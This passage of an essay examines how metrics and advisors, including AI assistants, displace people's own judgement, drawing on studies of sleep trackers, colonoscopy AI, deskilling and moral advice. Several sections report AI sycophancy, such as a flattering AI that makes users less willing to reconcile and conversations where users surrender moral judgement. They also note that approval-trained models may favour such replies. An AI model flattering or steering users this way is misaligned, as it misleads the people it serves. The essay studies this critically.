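Etkin builds on older research on rewards. In a 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett, children who had received a reward for colouring were later less interested in doing it without one. The usual explanation is that they inferred from the reward that they had been colouring to get it. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed many experiments of this kind and concluded that expecting a tangible reward reduces people's interest in an activity they already enjoy. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had argued from their own review that this happens only in limited conditions and that rewards do little harm overall.

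The points on which both sides agree matter more for measures than the points they dispute. Both accept that praise and other good news about a person's performance tend to increase interest, and that people have little interest to lose in a dull task. A bare count shows a walker how far she has gone. It is neither a reward nor praise, and whether it pleases her probably depends on how she interprets it. Someone who walks only because her doctor told her to has little pleasure to lose, and a rising total may be the most enjoyable part of the walk. Etkin's results for useful reading suggest the same. Her findings therefore can't be extended to every step counter, or to most of what people count at work.

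Losing interest also differs from value capture. A child who stops drawing once the rewards stop may just like drawing less, without having decided that rewards make a drawing good. Nguyen's academics might be as keen as ever on their work and still judge it by its citations.

### Told how well one slept

Most people wake up with some idea of how well they slept, and a sleep tracker also gives them a score. Researchers can test which one people rely on by showing them a made-up score.

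In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) told students that a new technique could use their heartbeat and brainwaves to measure how much of the previous night they had spent in REM sleep, the stage in which most dreams occur. Fifty students first rated how deeply they had slept. They then watched the experimenter calculate a figure of either 28.7%, supposedly above average, or 16.2%, supposedly below. Afterwards they listened to recorded numbers and added each one to the number before it. Students given the higher figure averaged 34.8 correct answers out of 50, and those given the lower figure averaged 22.1. The students' own ratings of their sleep didn't predict their test results.

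The experimenter knew who had received which score, and might have unintentionally treated the two groups differently. In a second experiment, 56 students each received one of the two scores, and someone else gave them the tests. The gap in adding numbers fell from about 12.7 points to 6.1. Students with the good score also thought of more words beginning with a given letter, averaging 51.0 against 43.9. The groups did not differ significantly in matching symbols to numbers or remembering digits.

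Draganich and Erdal also had two groups rate their sleep without receiving a score, to check that students weren't just performing as they thought the researchers wanted. Students' own ratings didn't significantly predict their results in either group, which Draganich and Erdal took as reassuring. But nobody had told these students that they had slept badly, so their results can't show how students behave when an experimenter has just said so. The results also don't show that a person's own sense of her sleep is worthless. In one of the groups, the ratings correlated .31 with scores for adding numbers and .33 with scores for finding words, but with only 29 students a correlation has to reach about .37 to be significant.

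Before the test, the experimenter also told the students that people's own ratings had little to do with how well they had really slept. The students trusted the number partly because of this claim, which was reasonable if they believed it. Even so, some went on using their own impressions. Among students given the bad score, those who thought they had slept well tended to find more words, with a correlation of .52. Draganich and Erdal suggest that people may resist unwelcome news more readily on a task that feels easy.

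No other team seems to have repeated the experiment directly. In a related one, Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues gave 63 people with insomnia watches that showed each of them a single false report on the previous night's sleep when they got up. *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) reports that by evening, those given a bad score felt less alert (by about 0.8 standard deviations) and more tired (by about 0.55) than those given a good one. But the two groups hardly differed on a test of vigilance. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on vigilance, though probably not one as large as the effect Draganich and Erdal found on adding numbers.

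So a false score can change how people say they feel without much affecting what they can do. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*, had earlier told 22 people with insomnia on three mornings that they had slept well or badly. Bad reports led to more negative thoughts, although there was no difference in how people had slept, as measured by motion sensors. Research on other false expectations gives mixed results. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes an experiment in which people believed that a tone would help or harm their thinking. The belief strongly affected how well they thought they had done, but not how well they did. In another experiment, students who believed that the answers to a test were flashing past too quickly to see got higher marks.

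Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, asked people to keep a sleep diary for a week, then emailed them a sleep score of 92 or 22 out of 100. Among the 46 who completed the study, the score made no significant difference to how much their minds raced at bedtime or to the sleep they recorded over the following week. Healthy sleepers may be harder to influence, although these participants averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire, where anything above 5 usually indicates poor sleep. They had also just spent a week recording their sleep, so they may have relied on their own evidence instead. The score came in a single email, which some may barely have looked at. The experiment also differed from Draganich and Erdal's in that it measured the next week's sleep rather than the same day's performance.

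In *Feeling Rested Improves Cognitive Performance Among University Students*, students who felt rested did better on a set of mental tests, while how long they had slept didn't predict their results. The students who felt rested were also less stressed, which could explain both the feeling and the better results. But if feeling rested does contain information that hours of sleep don't, someone who ignores it in favour of a tracker's number may be giving up the better signal.

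### When replacement is more likely

The best-supported conclusion is that a number can influence people who gain nothing by following it. The ice cream points show this most directly, and Etkin's page counts also support it. The law school deans whose budgets followed the rankings had funding to protect, but Etkin's students would have earned the same if they had read slowly and enjoyed the book. This makes Nguyen's account of why clear scores prevail more plausible, though it shows only the first step towards capture.

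People seem more likely to let a measure replace an aim when there is only one measure or when someone else chose the aim. Both findings come from one team's experiments and need repeating elsewhere. How much evidence a person has of her own and whether anyone has told her to distrust it probably matter too, but the sleep experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. Explaining a number may also help. In *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, 113 people with insomnia received either five weeks of real sleep data with guidance on how to read it, or general advice about sleep. The first group ended with milder symptoms, but nobody received the data without the guidance, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

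These experiments don't show whether anyone's values change lastingly. A student who chases points for seven minutes may forget them the same day, while Nguyen's Fitbit users say it took them years to lose sight of their health.

A suitable study would have to start following people before they had the measure. Researchers could recruit people who wanted to be healthier and had never worn a step counter, ask them what they meant by health, and offer them real choices, such as a free swimming lesson, which adds no steps, or a guided walk of the same length. A randomly chosen half would then get a counter, and a year later everyone would be offered similar choices. Nobody would wear a counter for the last month, so people who only wanted to raise their count or beat a friend's total would no longer have a reason to choose the walk.

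Some would choose to walk anyway because they were used to it or had come to enjoy it, and neither reason is capture. To test for capture, the researchers could give everyone good evidence that swimming would do more for their particular health problem. People who still cared about their health should then lean towards swimming, whatever their habits. If those who had worn the counter changed their minds less often than the others, and said that the swim "wouldn't count", the counter would probably have altered their standard.

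If 20% of people without a counter stuck with the walk, and 30% of those who had worn one did, the study would need about 290 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should ask again a year after taking the counters away, since losing a standard for a few months is much less serious than losing it permanently.

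## Whether judgement weakens when it is not used

Someone who takes off her step counter may remember that she wanted to be healthy and still be unable to tell whether she has had an active day. Kant feared this kind of loss, but his only support for it was an image of infants in a walking cart. Researchers have begun to test it, mostly on people who use AI for technical work. They have found that people sometimes follow a machine when it is wrong, do worse once it is gone, or never learn the skill because they started out with its help. Not all of this is deskilling, because people lose a skill only if they can no longer do something they could once do alone.

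### Following a signal that is wrong

Automation bias is a tendency to trust an automated aid over better evidence. The donor would show it if she had the report of the rotting nets in front of her and still gave to the charity because of its tick. She would also show it if she stopped reading such reports because she assumed the site would have flagged any problem.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) mentions two experiments on how carefully doctors look. In one, doctors examining the bowel moved their eyes less when an AI system was helping them to spot growths. In the other, doctors reading breast scans became significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. Neither experiment shows that the doctors had lost any skill, because doctors who relax when they expect help may concentrate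 as well as ever when they know they are working without it.

Following wrong advice isn't always a bias either. The donor whose friend was right 80% of the time did best by always following him, even though he was wrong and she would have been right in 12% of choices. She would be biased only if she had enough evidence to recognise some of those cases and followed him anyway.

### Doctors who got used to help

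Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors performed without an AI system they had started to use. At four centres in Poland, 19 doctors used a camera to search patients' bowels for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and their average experience was 28 years. In late 2021 the centres installed a system that marks possible adenomas on the screen, and ran it on some days but not others. In roughly the three months before the installation, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when the system was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

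Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working alone. That seems more likely than that they forgot so much so quickly after decades of practice. Advanced adenomas are usually larger, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

However, the study was observational, and other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. In Science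 Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

The results from days when the system was on add to this doubt. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found on their own a few months earlier. Yet in 20 randomised trials, such systems raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. Perhaps the doctors had become careless enough to cancel out the system's help, but the patients that winter may simply have had fewer adenomas.

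Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a single centre that had installed a similar system in half of its examination units. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, they compared more than 4,700 matched examinations and found no decline in those done without the system. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved even without its help, while the others neither improved significantly nor got worse. This study was also observational and left out novices, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the system.

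The editorial contrasts this with the Polish study, where it says the decline was greatest among less experienced doctors. But Budzyń and colleagues don't report that, and all the doctors they studied were experienced. The evidence so far doesn't show whether experienced doctors get worse after working with AI.

Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials of these systems usually compare the same doctors with and without help. If doctors who have got used to the help do worse without it, such trials exaggerate how much the system improves on a doctor who never had it. Meehl's early comparisons don't have this problem, because the clinicians had mostly never worked with a formula.

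### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly chose who would get help from an AI assistant, so they could be more confident about cause and effect. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. The assistant would give participants the right answer if they asked. After 5 to 12 questions, the researchers removed it without warning and gave everyone three more questions. The table shows the results for those last three.

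| Experiment | Solved after having AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after having AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with an assistant could pass that test by asking it, even if they were bad at fractions. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without an assistant and only 6 of the 191 with one. In the second experiment, they instead tested everyone on fractions beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

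People who had used the assistant also skipped more questions, although the difference in the second experiment could easily be due to chance. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had given up. They suggest that people expect problems to take less time after getting instant answers, and find working alone more of an effort. But even if people could have solved every extra question they skipped, the skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment.

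The rest of the gap does not necessarily mean that anyone had lost a skill. People without the assistant had just practised by themselves, while in the second experiment, 61% of those with it said they had mainly asked it for answers. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or explanations and 77% for people who never had the assistant. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn, though the groups had scored about the same on the earlier test.

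These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant. The effect might wear off within hours, or it might build up in someone who asks for answers every day. These experiments can't show which is more likely.

### Skills that people never learn

Kant's infants had never walked, so they had no skill to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 experienced programmers who were in a similar position because they had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half were given access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

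The programmers with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15% of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin report 17%). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which may be how they learnt. This fits Kant's remark that a few falls would teach people to walk. It also suggests that a beginner who relies on AI may be especially slow to learn to spot its mistakes.

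The assistant didn't affect everyone in the same way. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers at work and sorted most of those with AI into groups. Twelve had relied on it heavily to write or correct their code, and their groups averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Another twelve had asked it to explain things, and their groups averaged at least 65%. Two of this second twelve had copied the AI's code and then asked it questions until they understood what they had copied. They averaged 86%. This is weak evidence, because there were only two of them and they chose their own method, but they did what Hazlett thinks the donor can do, which is to accept a verdict and then ask for the reasons.

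Liu and colleagues describe a similar result from a larger classroom experiment, *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and co-authors. High school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A tutor version designed to guide students rather than give them answers partly prevented this. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which André Barcaui found that AI-assisted coursework did lasting harm to undergraduates' results.

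In other experiments, people lost only the benefit of the help when it was taken away. Shen and Tamkin mention one in which AI improved people's work on writing tasks, such as drafting a performance review, but the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone. Similarly, a donor whose choices get worse when the rating site is down has lost a useful signal, but she may judge as well as she did before she found the site.

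*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that using AI either makes no difference to how well people later perform without it or makes them perform worse, depending a lot on how they use it. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments that can measure learning involve few people, and companies' records of AI use, which cover millions, don't show what those people can do without AI.

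### Moral advice from machines

The tasks described so far had right answers. Researchers can't easily mark a moral judgement as correct, so in experiments on moral advice they usually test only whether the advice changes people's verdicts.

In a 2023 study, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got inconsistent answers. They then showed people its advice for or against the sacrifice. The advice swayed people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then and may no longer be so inconsistent, but people's readiness to take its advice is still of interest.

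More recent experiments have used people's own problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites two from 2025. In one, by Myra Cheng and co-authors, people who discussed a real quarrel with an AI that flatters its users became less willing to make peace. In the other, a randomised trial by Lennart Luettgau and co-authors, people tended to follow an AI's advice about their personal lives, with no clear lasting benefit to their well-being.

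These findings show that AI can change what people think and do about moral and personal questions, but not that people become worse at judging. Someone who accepts a chatbot's argument may not be deferring in Howell's sense, since she may now believe the conclusion for the reasons in the argument. Even if she is deferring, she might think just as well about her next quarrel without the chatbot.

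### A million and a half conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of people handing over their judgement in ordinary use of AI. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

They describe a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might mislead her about which animals live there, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment that she sends even though it doesn't express her view.

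Since they couldn't see people's values or what they did later, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. For value judgements, this means that a user hands over moral judgements, or her understanding of her own values, to the AI. They used another AI model to rate each relevant conversation on four levels:

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
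| None | The AI helps the user to work out her own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | She occasionally asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | She regularly asks it to judge right and wrong, for example whether she is a good person |
| Severe | She systematically hands over her moral judgement, for example by saying that she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |

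According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 2,100 reached the severe level for value judgements. Its chart shows about 1 in 210 at the moderate level and about 1 in 70 at the mild level. All three kinds of potential harm were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% reached at least the moderate level for one of them. People typically asked whether they had been in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and rarely challenged the answer.

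These figures are rough. The AI's ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" would count as agreeing with "severe". The definitions also refer to what someone does "regularly" or "systematically", but Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately. They could have mistaken one bad evening for a habit, or missed someone who asks Claude a single moral question every day.

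Sharma and colleagues don't regard deferring or losing a skill as harmful in itself. They note that children appropriately defer to their parents, and they don't count someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars as disempowered. Losing a skill matters to them when a person needs it to see the world accurately, to tell what she values, or to act on those values. Judging what is good would be such a skill, but the study didn't test whether anyone had lost it.

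Direct signs of harm were rarer. In about 1 conversation in 5,600, someone seemed to have acted against their own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and later told Claude that it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These users expressed regret about their actions, but in the main sample Sharma and colleagues found no case where someone had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. As they point out, it may still have happened, since a person might not notice the change, or might notice it later and have no reason to tell Claude.

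Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with at least moderate potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that someone had actually made value judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values. But they often identified these cases by expressions of regret, so low ratings were expected. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs up more often than average.

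A thumbs up is a coarse proxy for whether a conversation served the user's interests. It has only two values, covers the whole conversation, and comes only from people who choose to give a rating. They usually press the button before they know how things will turn out. Someone told that her husband is to blame for everything may be grateful that night and regret it within a month. A harmful conversation can also get a good rating because of the harm it did, since a person who has come to believe something false will probably be glad to have learnt it.

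This matters if developers train a model to earn approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard model that Anthropic trains to predict which replies people prefer. They used it to choose among Claude's replies to 360 invented conversations in which users invited Claude to take over their judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring replies made Claude neither much more nor much less likely to do so.

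### From technical skill to judging what is good

None of these studies tested whether people became worse at moral or aesthetic judgement after deferring for a long time. How far the results apply to those kinds of judgement depends on which part of judging someone delegates.

Much of what the donor needs to know to assess a food bank is technical, so the results on programming probably apply quite well. If she has followed the tick since she was eighteen and has never read a charity's accounts, she is unlikely to have learnt how. The studies of doctors give less reason to think she would forget how once she had learnt.

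The results are weaker evidence about her ability to weigh a hungry neighbour against a child with malaria abroad. She makes related judgements whenever she divides her time among her friends or settles a quarrel between her children, so she still uses this ability even if the site chooses her charities. She also gets less feedback on such judgements than a programmer gets on code. Bad code often fails at once, but she may never find out that she gave unfairly. She may therefore learn less from practice, and so lose less by going without it. But she would also have more trouble noticing if her judgement got worse.

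The finding that people give up sooner might carry over to moral judgement better than the findings about skill. Someone used to an instant verdict may lose patience with any question that takes all evening, including a moral one. This is only a guess, since Liu and colleagues tested nothing like a moral question.

A better test could use committees that give small grants to local charities. Researchers would first test the judgement of both new and experienced members. For a year, a randomly chosen half would receive an adviser's yes or no on each application, and the rest would decide without one. The researchers would then test everyone again without the adviser. If experienced members who had the adviser got worse compared with those who didn't, that would suggest they had lost skill. If newcomers who had the adviser improved less than the other newcomers, they probably failed to develop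 skill they would otherwise have gained.

The researchers could score the practical side by asking members to predict how past grants had turned out. For the moral side, they could test the abilities that Hills lists. They might hide a detail in an application, such as a photograph of a patient who never gave permission, and see who noticed it and could explain why it mattered. They could also check whether members changed their verdicts when a morally important fact changed but not when only the applicant's name did. A member could pass all of these tests and still have bad values, but if she had passed them a year earlier and now failed, her judgement would have changed.

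If the effect were as small as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the study would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. It would also be hard to keep the members without an adviser from finding one. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway.

The researchers should also let everyone decide on a few more grants without help, then test them again. If the experienced members soon judged as well as before, the donor could go years without using her own judgement and lose little, provided she had first learnt to judge.

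## Ways to use a signal and keep one's own judgement

A donor who has learnt to judge charities can follow the tick for years and still drop it if it becomes unreliable. This suggests a compromise between the three views, which is that a signal does no harm as long as its user could check and replace it. People who favour following the better signal can accept this, since even Zagzebski's account of authority requires the follower to have good grounds for trust. Nguyen explicitly says that such use is not value capture. Howell could accept the compromise as practical advice, but he would add that a donor who defers on moral questions may still not see for herself why her verdicts are right.

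People also have to use their ability to check, because a donor who never looks into a charity is no safer for being able to spot a bad one.

### Controlled use of a step counter

Nguyen considers a person's use of a proxy controlled if she selects, monitors and adapts it in light of her own richer values. In his example, he wants to feel good in his body, manage complicated physical tasks comfortably, and lose the clumsy, broken feeling he gets from too much time at a laptop. He can't think about all that in the rush of a day, so he puts on a Fitbit and aims for more steps. After a few months, he asks whether he is happier, his body works better, and he feels less broken. If so, he carries on. If not, he tries another goal. If the answer is mixed, he might keep the steps and add a goal or two.

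Between reviews he may chase steps as single-mindedly as John and Shelley did. He is still in control because none of his review questions is about steps. He would lose control if he began to use his step count to answer them, for example by deciding that he must be fitter because he walks 12,000 steps a day. He might still hold reviews and sincerely believe he was monitoring the Fitbit, but it would pass every time because he would be judging it by its own count.

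Metrics may also make people less likely to hold a review at all. Nguyen, in *Objectivity Laundering*, argues that reflective control involves making a choice, and that metrics hide that there was a choice. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about his book, describes how he absorbed philosophy's journal rankings without anyone telling him to care about them. By the time he rejected the rankings, he had spent ten years in the profession and was so bored with his own writing that he nearly left. So someone can notice a problem through a feeling that doesn't depend on the metric, even after the metric has shaped their idea of success. But Nguyen noticed late, and boredom wouldn't help the donor find out whether her nets were working.

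### Changing, combining and dropping proxies

Neth considers several remedies for proxy failure and finds serious problems with all of them. One is to change the proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out an exact version, which starts from the sensitivity of each feature,

(∂*u*/∂*sᵢ*) ÷ (∂*c*/∂*sᵢ*),

where *u* is true value, *c* is cost and *sᵢ* is the level of feature *i*. This is roughly how much good a little more spending on that feature would do. The proxy covers only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and everything else stays fixed. Pursuing it moves resources from where they do least good to where they do most. If the proxy keeps changing to track these features, the process leads to the best feasible state, assuming Compactness.

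In the earlier net charity example, with nets at 4 and care at 2, a little more spending on care does four times as much good as the same spending on nets. The director should therefore shift money to care until the two are equal.

To do this, she has to measure every feature and its effect on true value. Neth points out that someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. She could try something cruder, such as pursuing nets for a while and then care, but she would still have to know when to change. If she pursued care for too long, she would end up with nets at 2 and care at 4, no better off than before she switched.

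She could also use several proxies at once, such as nets delivered, training visits, and nets still hanging a year later. Machine learning researchers do something similar, and in the accounting experiments, managers paid on several measures were less likely to confuse a measure with its aim. But Neth notes that a set of proxies can still miss whatever nobody can measure. If none of the director's three measures reflects whether her staff treat villagers with respect, pushing hard to improve all three may still make the staff less respectful.

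The least demanding remedy is to pursue a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, not by how much. Neth warns that this approach may not lead to the best state, or even to any improvement, since the proxy might do harm from the start.

In the example, however, it works very well. If the director starts with nets and care both at 3 and stops as soon as her spare money runs out, she is within 0.06 of the best possible result, but if she doesn't notice the decline until nets reach 4, she has lost the whole gain.

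### Noticing in time

The compromise protects people's judgement only while they still have enough of it to notice a problem and stop in time, and displacement may already have damaged that judgement. A donor who lets the tick decide for her, but keeps her own standard and her ability to assess charities, can look at what a charity has done and see that things are getting worse. If the tick has become her standard, she will look at the tick and conclude that all is well. If she has lost the ability to assess a charity, she may worry that something is wrong but be unable to tell.

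One partial solution is to choose the test before adopting the signal. Someone buying a step counter could write down in January that he wants to climb four flights of stairs comfortably, and try it in June, so that he doesn't have to rely on whatever "fit" has come to mean to him by then. The donor could write down what she expects a good charity to have achieved in two years, and which findings would make her leave the site. *Tools for deferring gracefully* similarly recommends saying what would make one stop trusting an advisor, such as fake credentials or visible errors that matter to their case.

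The donor could give her list to a friend who doesn't use the site, in case she stops looking at it. But if her values change for good reasons, keeping to the list would mean following a standard she has outgrown. She can't always tell on her own whether she has learnt something or just adopted the site's standards, though her friend may ask useful questions.

### Judging before seeing the advice

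A simpler precaution is to form one's own judgement before looking at the signal. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as correct only if both matched the choice of a panel of experts. In one scenario, a student rarely volunteered answers but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

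Half of the AI recommendations were misleading. One group of 72 people recorded their own answers before seeing each recommendation, and another group of 76 saw the recommendation before answering. Both groups could then revise their answers.

| Result | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Repeated the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
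| Correct when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct without advice, two weeks later | 47.2% | 40.8% |

Judging first clearly helped when the advice was wrong. It made little difference when the advice was right, though the study was too small to rule out a real loss of accuracy. If these figures are accurate, judging first raises overall accuracy unless the advice is right more than about 94% of the time. But at the unfavourable end of Yan's margin of error, judging first would lower accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points when the advice was right, and would raise overall accuracy only if the advice was right less than about 57% of the time. So the experiment doesn't show whether the donor should judge first when her friend is right 80% of the time.

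The later test was inconclusive about whether judging first preserves skill. The difference could easily be due to chance, and trainees who never had AI scored 45.2%. Besides the order, the two procedures also differed in that only one group had committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that bad advice may still sway people who first judged correctly on their own. They asked 150 Spanish participants to judge the guilt of three defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong about the last one. Of those who judged that defendant before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. But when the first group then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer, only 43.2% were right.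 This was not significantly different from the other group's 34.2% on the same task.

Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's mistaken verdict, while 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. Choosing "medium" is a fairly sensible reaction when a source that has just been right twice disagrees, but here it was wrong.

Results from doctors suggest that it matters less whether people form their own opinion before or after seeing advice when the advice is very good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, doctors who got the AI's opinion first scored 3 percentage points higher than those who got it second, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports the two groups' scores as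 85% and 82%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. The advice had so few errors that a doctor's own first opinion had little chance to help.

Judging first also lets people discover that they have no opinion. A donor who checks the tick before thinking may never find that out. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when no money was at stake, people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, the rate with advice rose to only 7%.

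### Asking for reasons

The donor might hope that an advisor's reasons will help her recognise bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By that definition, someone who always follows a good advisor may choose well without relying on him appropriately.

Explanations don't reliably help people tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, and varied how detailed the advice was and whether it came with an explanation in ordinary language. These changes affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told its good advice from its bad. The results were close to what one would expect if some groups had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

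People may need to work through the reasons they are given. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection made people rely less on wrong advice and decide more accurately. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) mentions evidence that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The donor should therefore be careful with reasons that support what she already wanted to do. She could ask her friend which facts would have changed his mind, then check one of them.

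Even if reasons don't help her to catch mistakes, they still make it easier to understand the verdict and to revise it later.

### Saying what is borrowed, and choosing where to judge

*Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends that people say openly when they are deferring, name the source, and report separately what they would have thought on their own. This helps other people most. If two friends recommend a charity to a donor because both saw its tick of approval, the donor might count their advice as two pieces of evidence when it is one.

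The same habit would prevent the cascade at the charity fair. The third donor could say, "My own evidence was against this charity, but I'm giving because the first two did." If everyone spoke like this, later donors would know the evidence of everyone before them and could still copy when that was best. But people have to be willing to admit they are copying, which is easier if their friends don't expect them to have worked everything out for themselves.

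Admitting that a belief is borrowed doesn't make it more accurate. A hundred donors could say that they rely on the site and still share its mistake. But because they said so, a critic would know to examine the site's formula rather than argue with each donor.

The essay also advises people to treat advisors as stewards of their judgements. A steward has practical control, but the person who granted that control can take it back and should keep a record of how the steward used it. This resembles controlled use, applied to an advisor instead of a metric.

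The donor can't keep such an account for everything, so she has to choose where to judge for herself. The essay suggests looking for an easier question whose answer makes a harder one unnecessary. She may not know whether nets save more lives per dollar than vaccines, but she can refuse to fund a charity that lies to the villagers. The essay also quotes Descartes, who adopted a provisional moral code to live by while he doubted everything else. In the same way, the donor could keep using the tick to choose charities while she investigates whether she should.

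The essay advises taking seriously the time and effort that investigating requires, which is a reason not to try this everywhere. The former nurse has a good reason to start with clinics, since she knows most about them. Someone who mainly wants to become a better moral judge might start with questions where her mistakes would do little harm to other people.

### A record of 40 decisions

Suppose the donor picks one charity from each of 40 pairs and writes down each choice before asking her friend for his. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard experimental version of this, in which people make a prediction, see advice, and then decide. In this invented case, the donor also waits a year for inspectors' reports on both charities in each pair. She and her friend agree on 28 pairs and differ on 12. The reports favour his choice in 9 of the 12 and hers in 3.

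They would have made the same choice in the other 28 cases, so only the 12 where they differed can help her decide whom to follow. He was right in 9 of those, so always following him would have given her six more good choices than always following herself. If they were equally good at settling their disagreements, he would still win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time, and a plausible range for his true share of wins is 43% to 95%. This is far from proof, but she has to follow somebody. If she began with no idea of how often he would win, the odds are now about 20 to 1 that he is the better guide when they differ, so she should defer to him by default.

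She should also study the 3 cases where she was right. Suppose all of them involved clinics. That might reflect her nursing experience, but if she compares 12 cases on enough features, she will probably find something her 3 successes share. She should write down her prediction about clinics, keep following her friend, and see who is right the next few times they disagree about a clinic. If he were right in three-quarters of such disagreements, she would have only a 1 in 256 chance of being right four times in a row.

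She could note beside each first choice whether she had a definite reason or was mostly guessing. She could then separate her deliberate exceptions from her slips, which Grove and Meehl couldn't do for clinicians, and compare her success in each. She should also look at the 28 agreements, because if the reports show that both of them were often wrong, they may be missing the same things.

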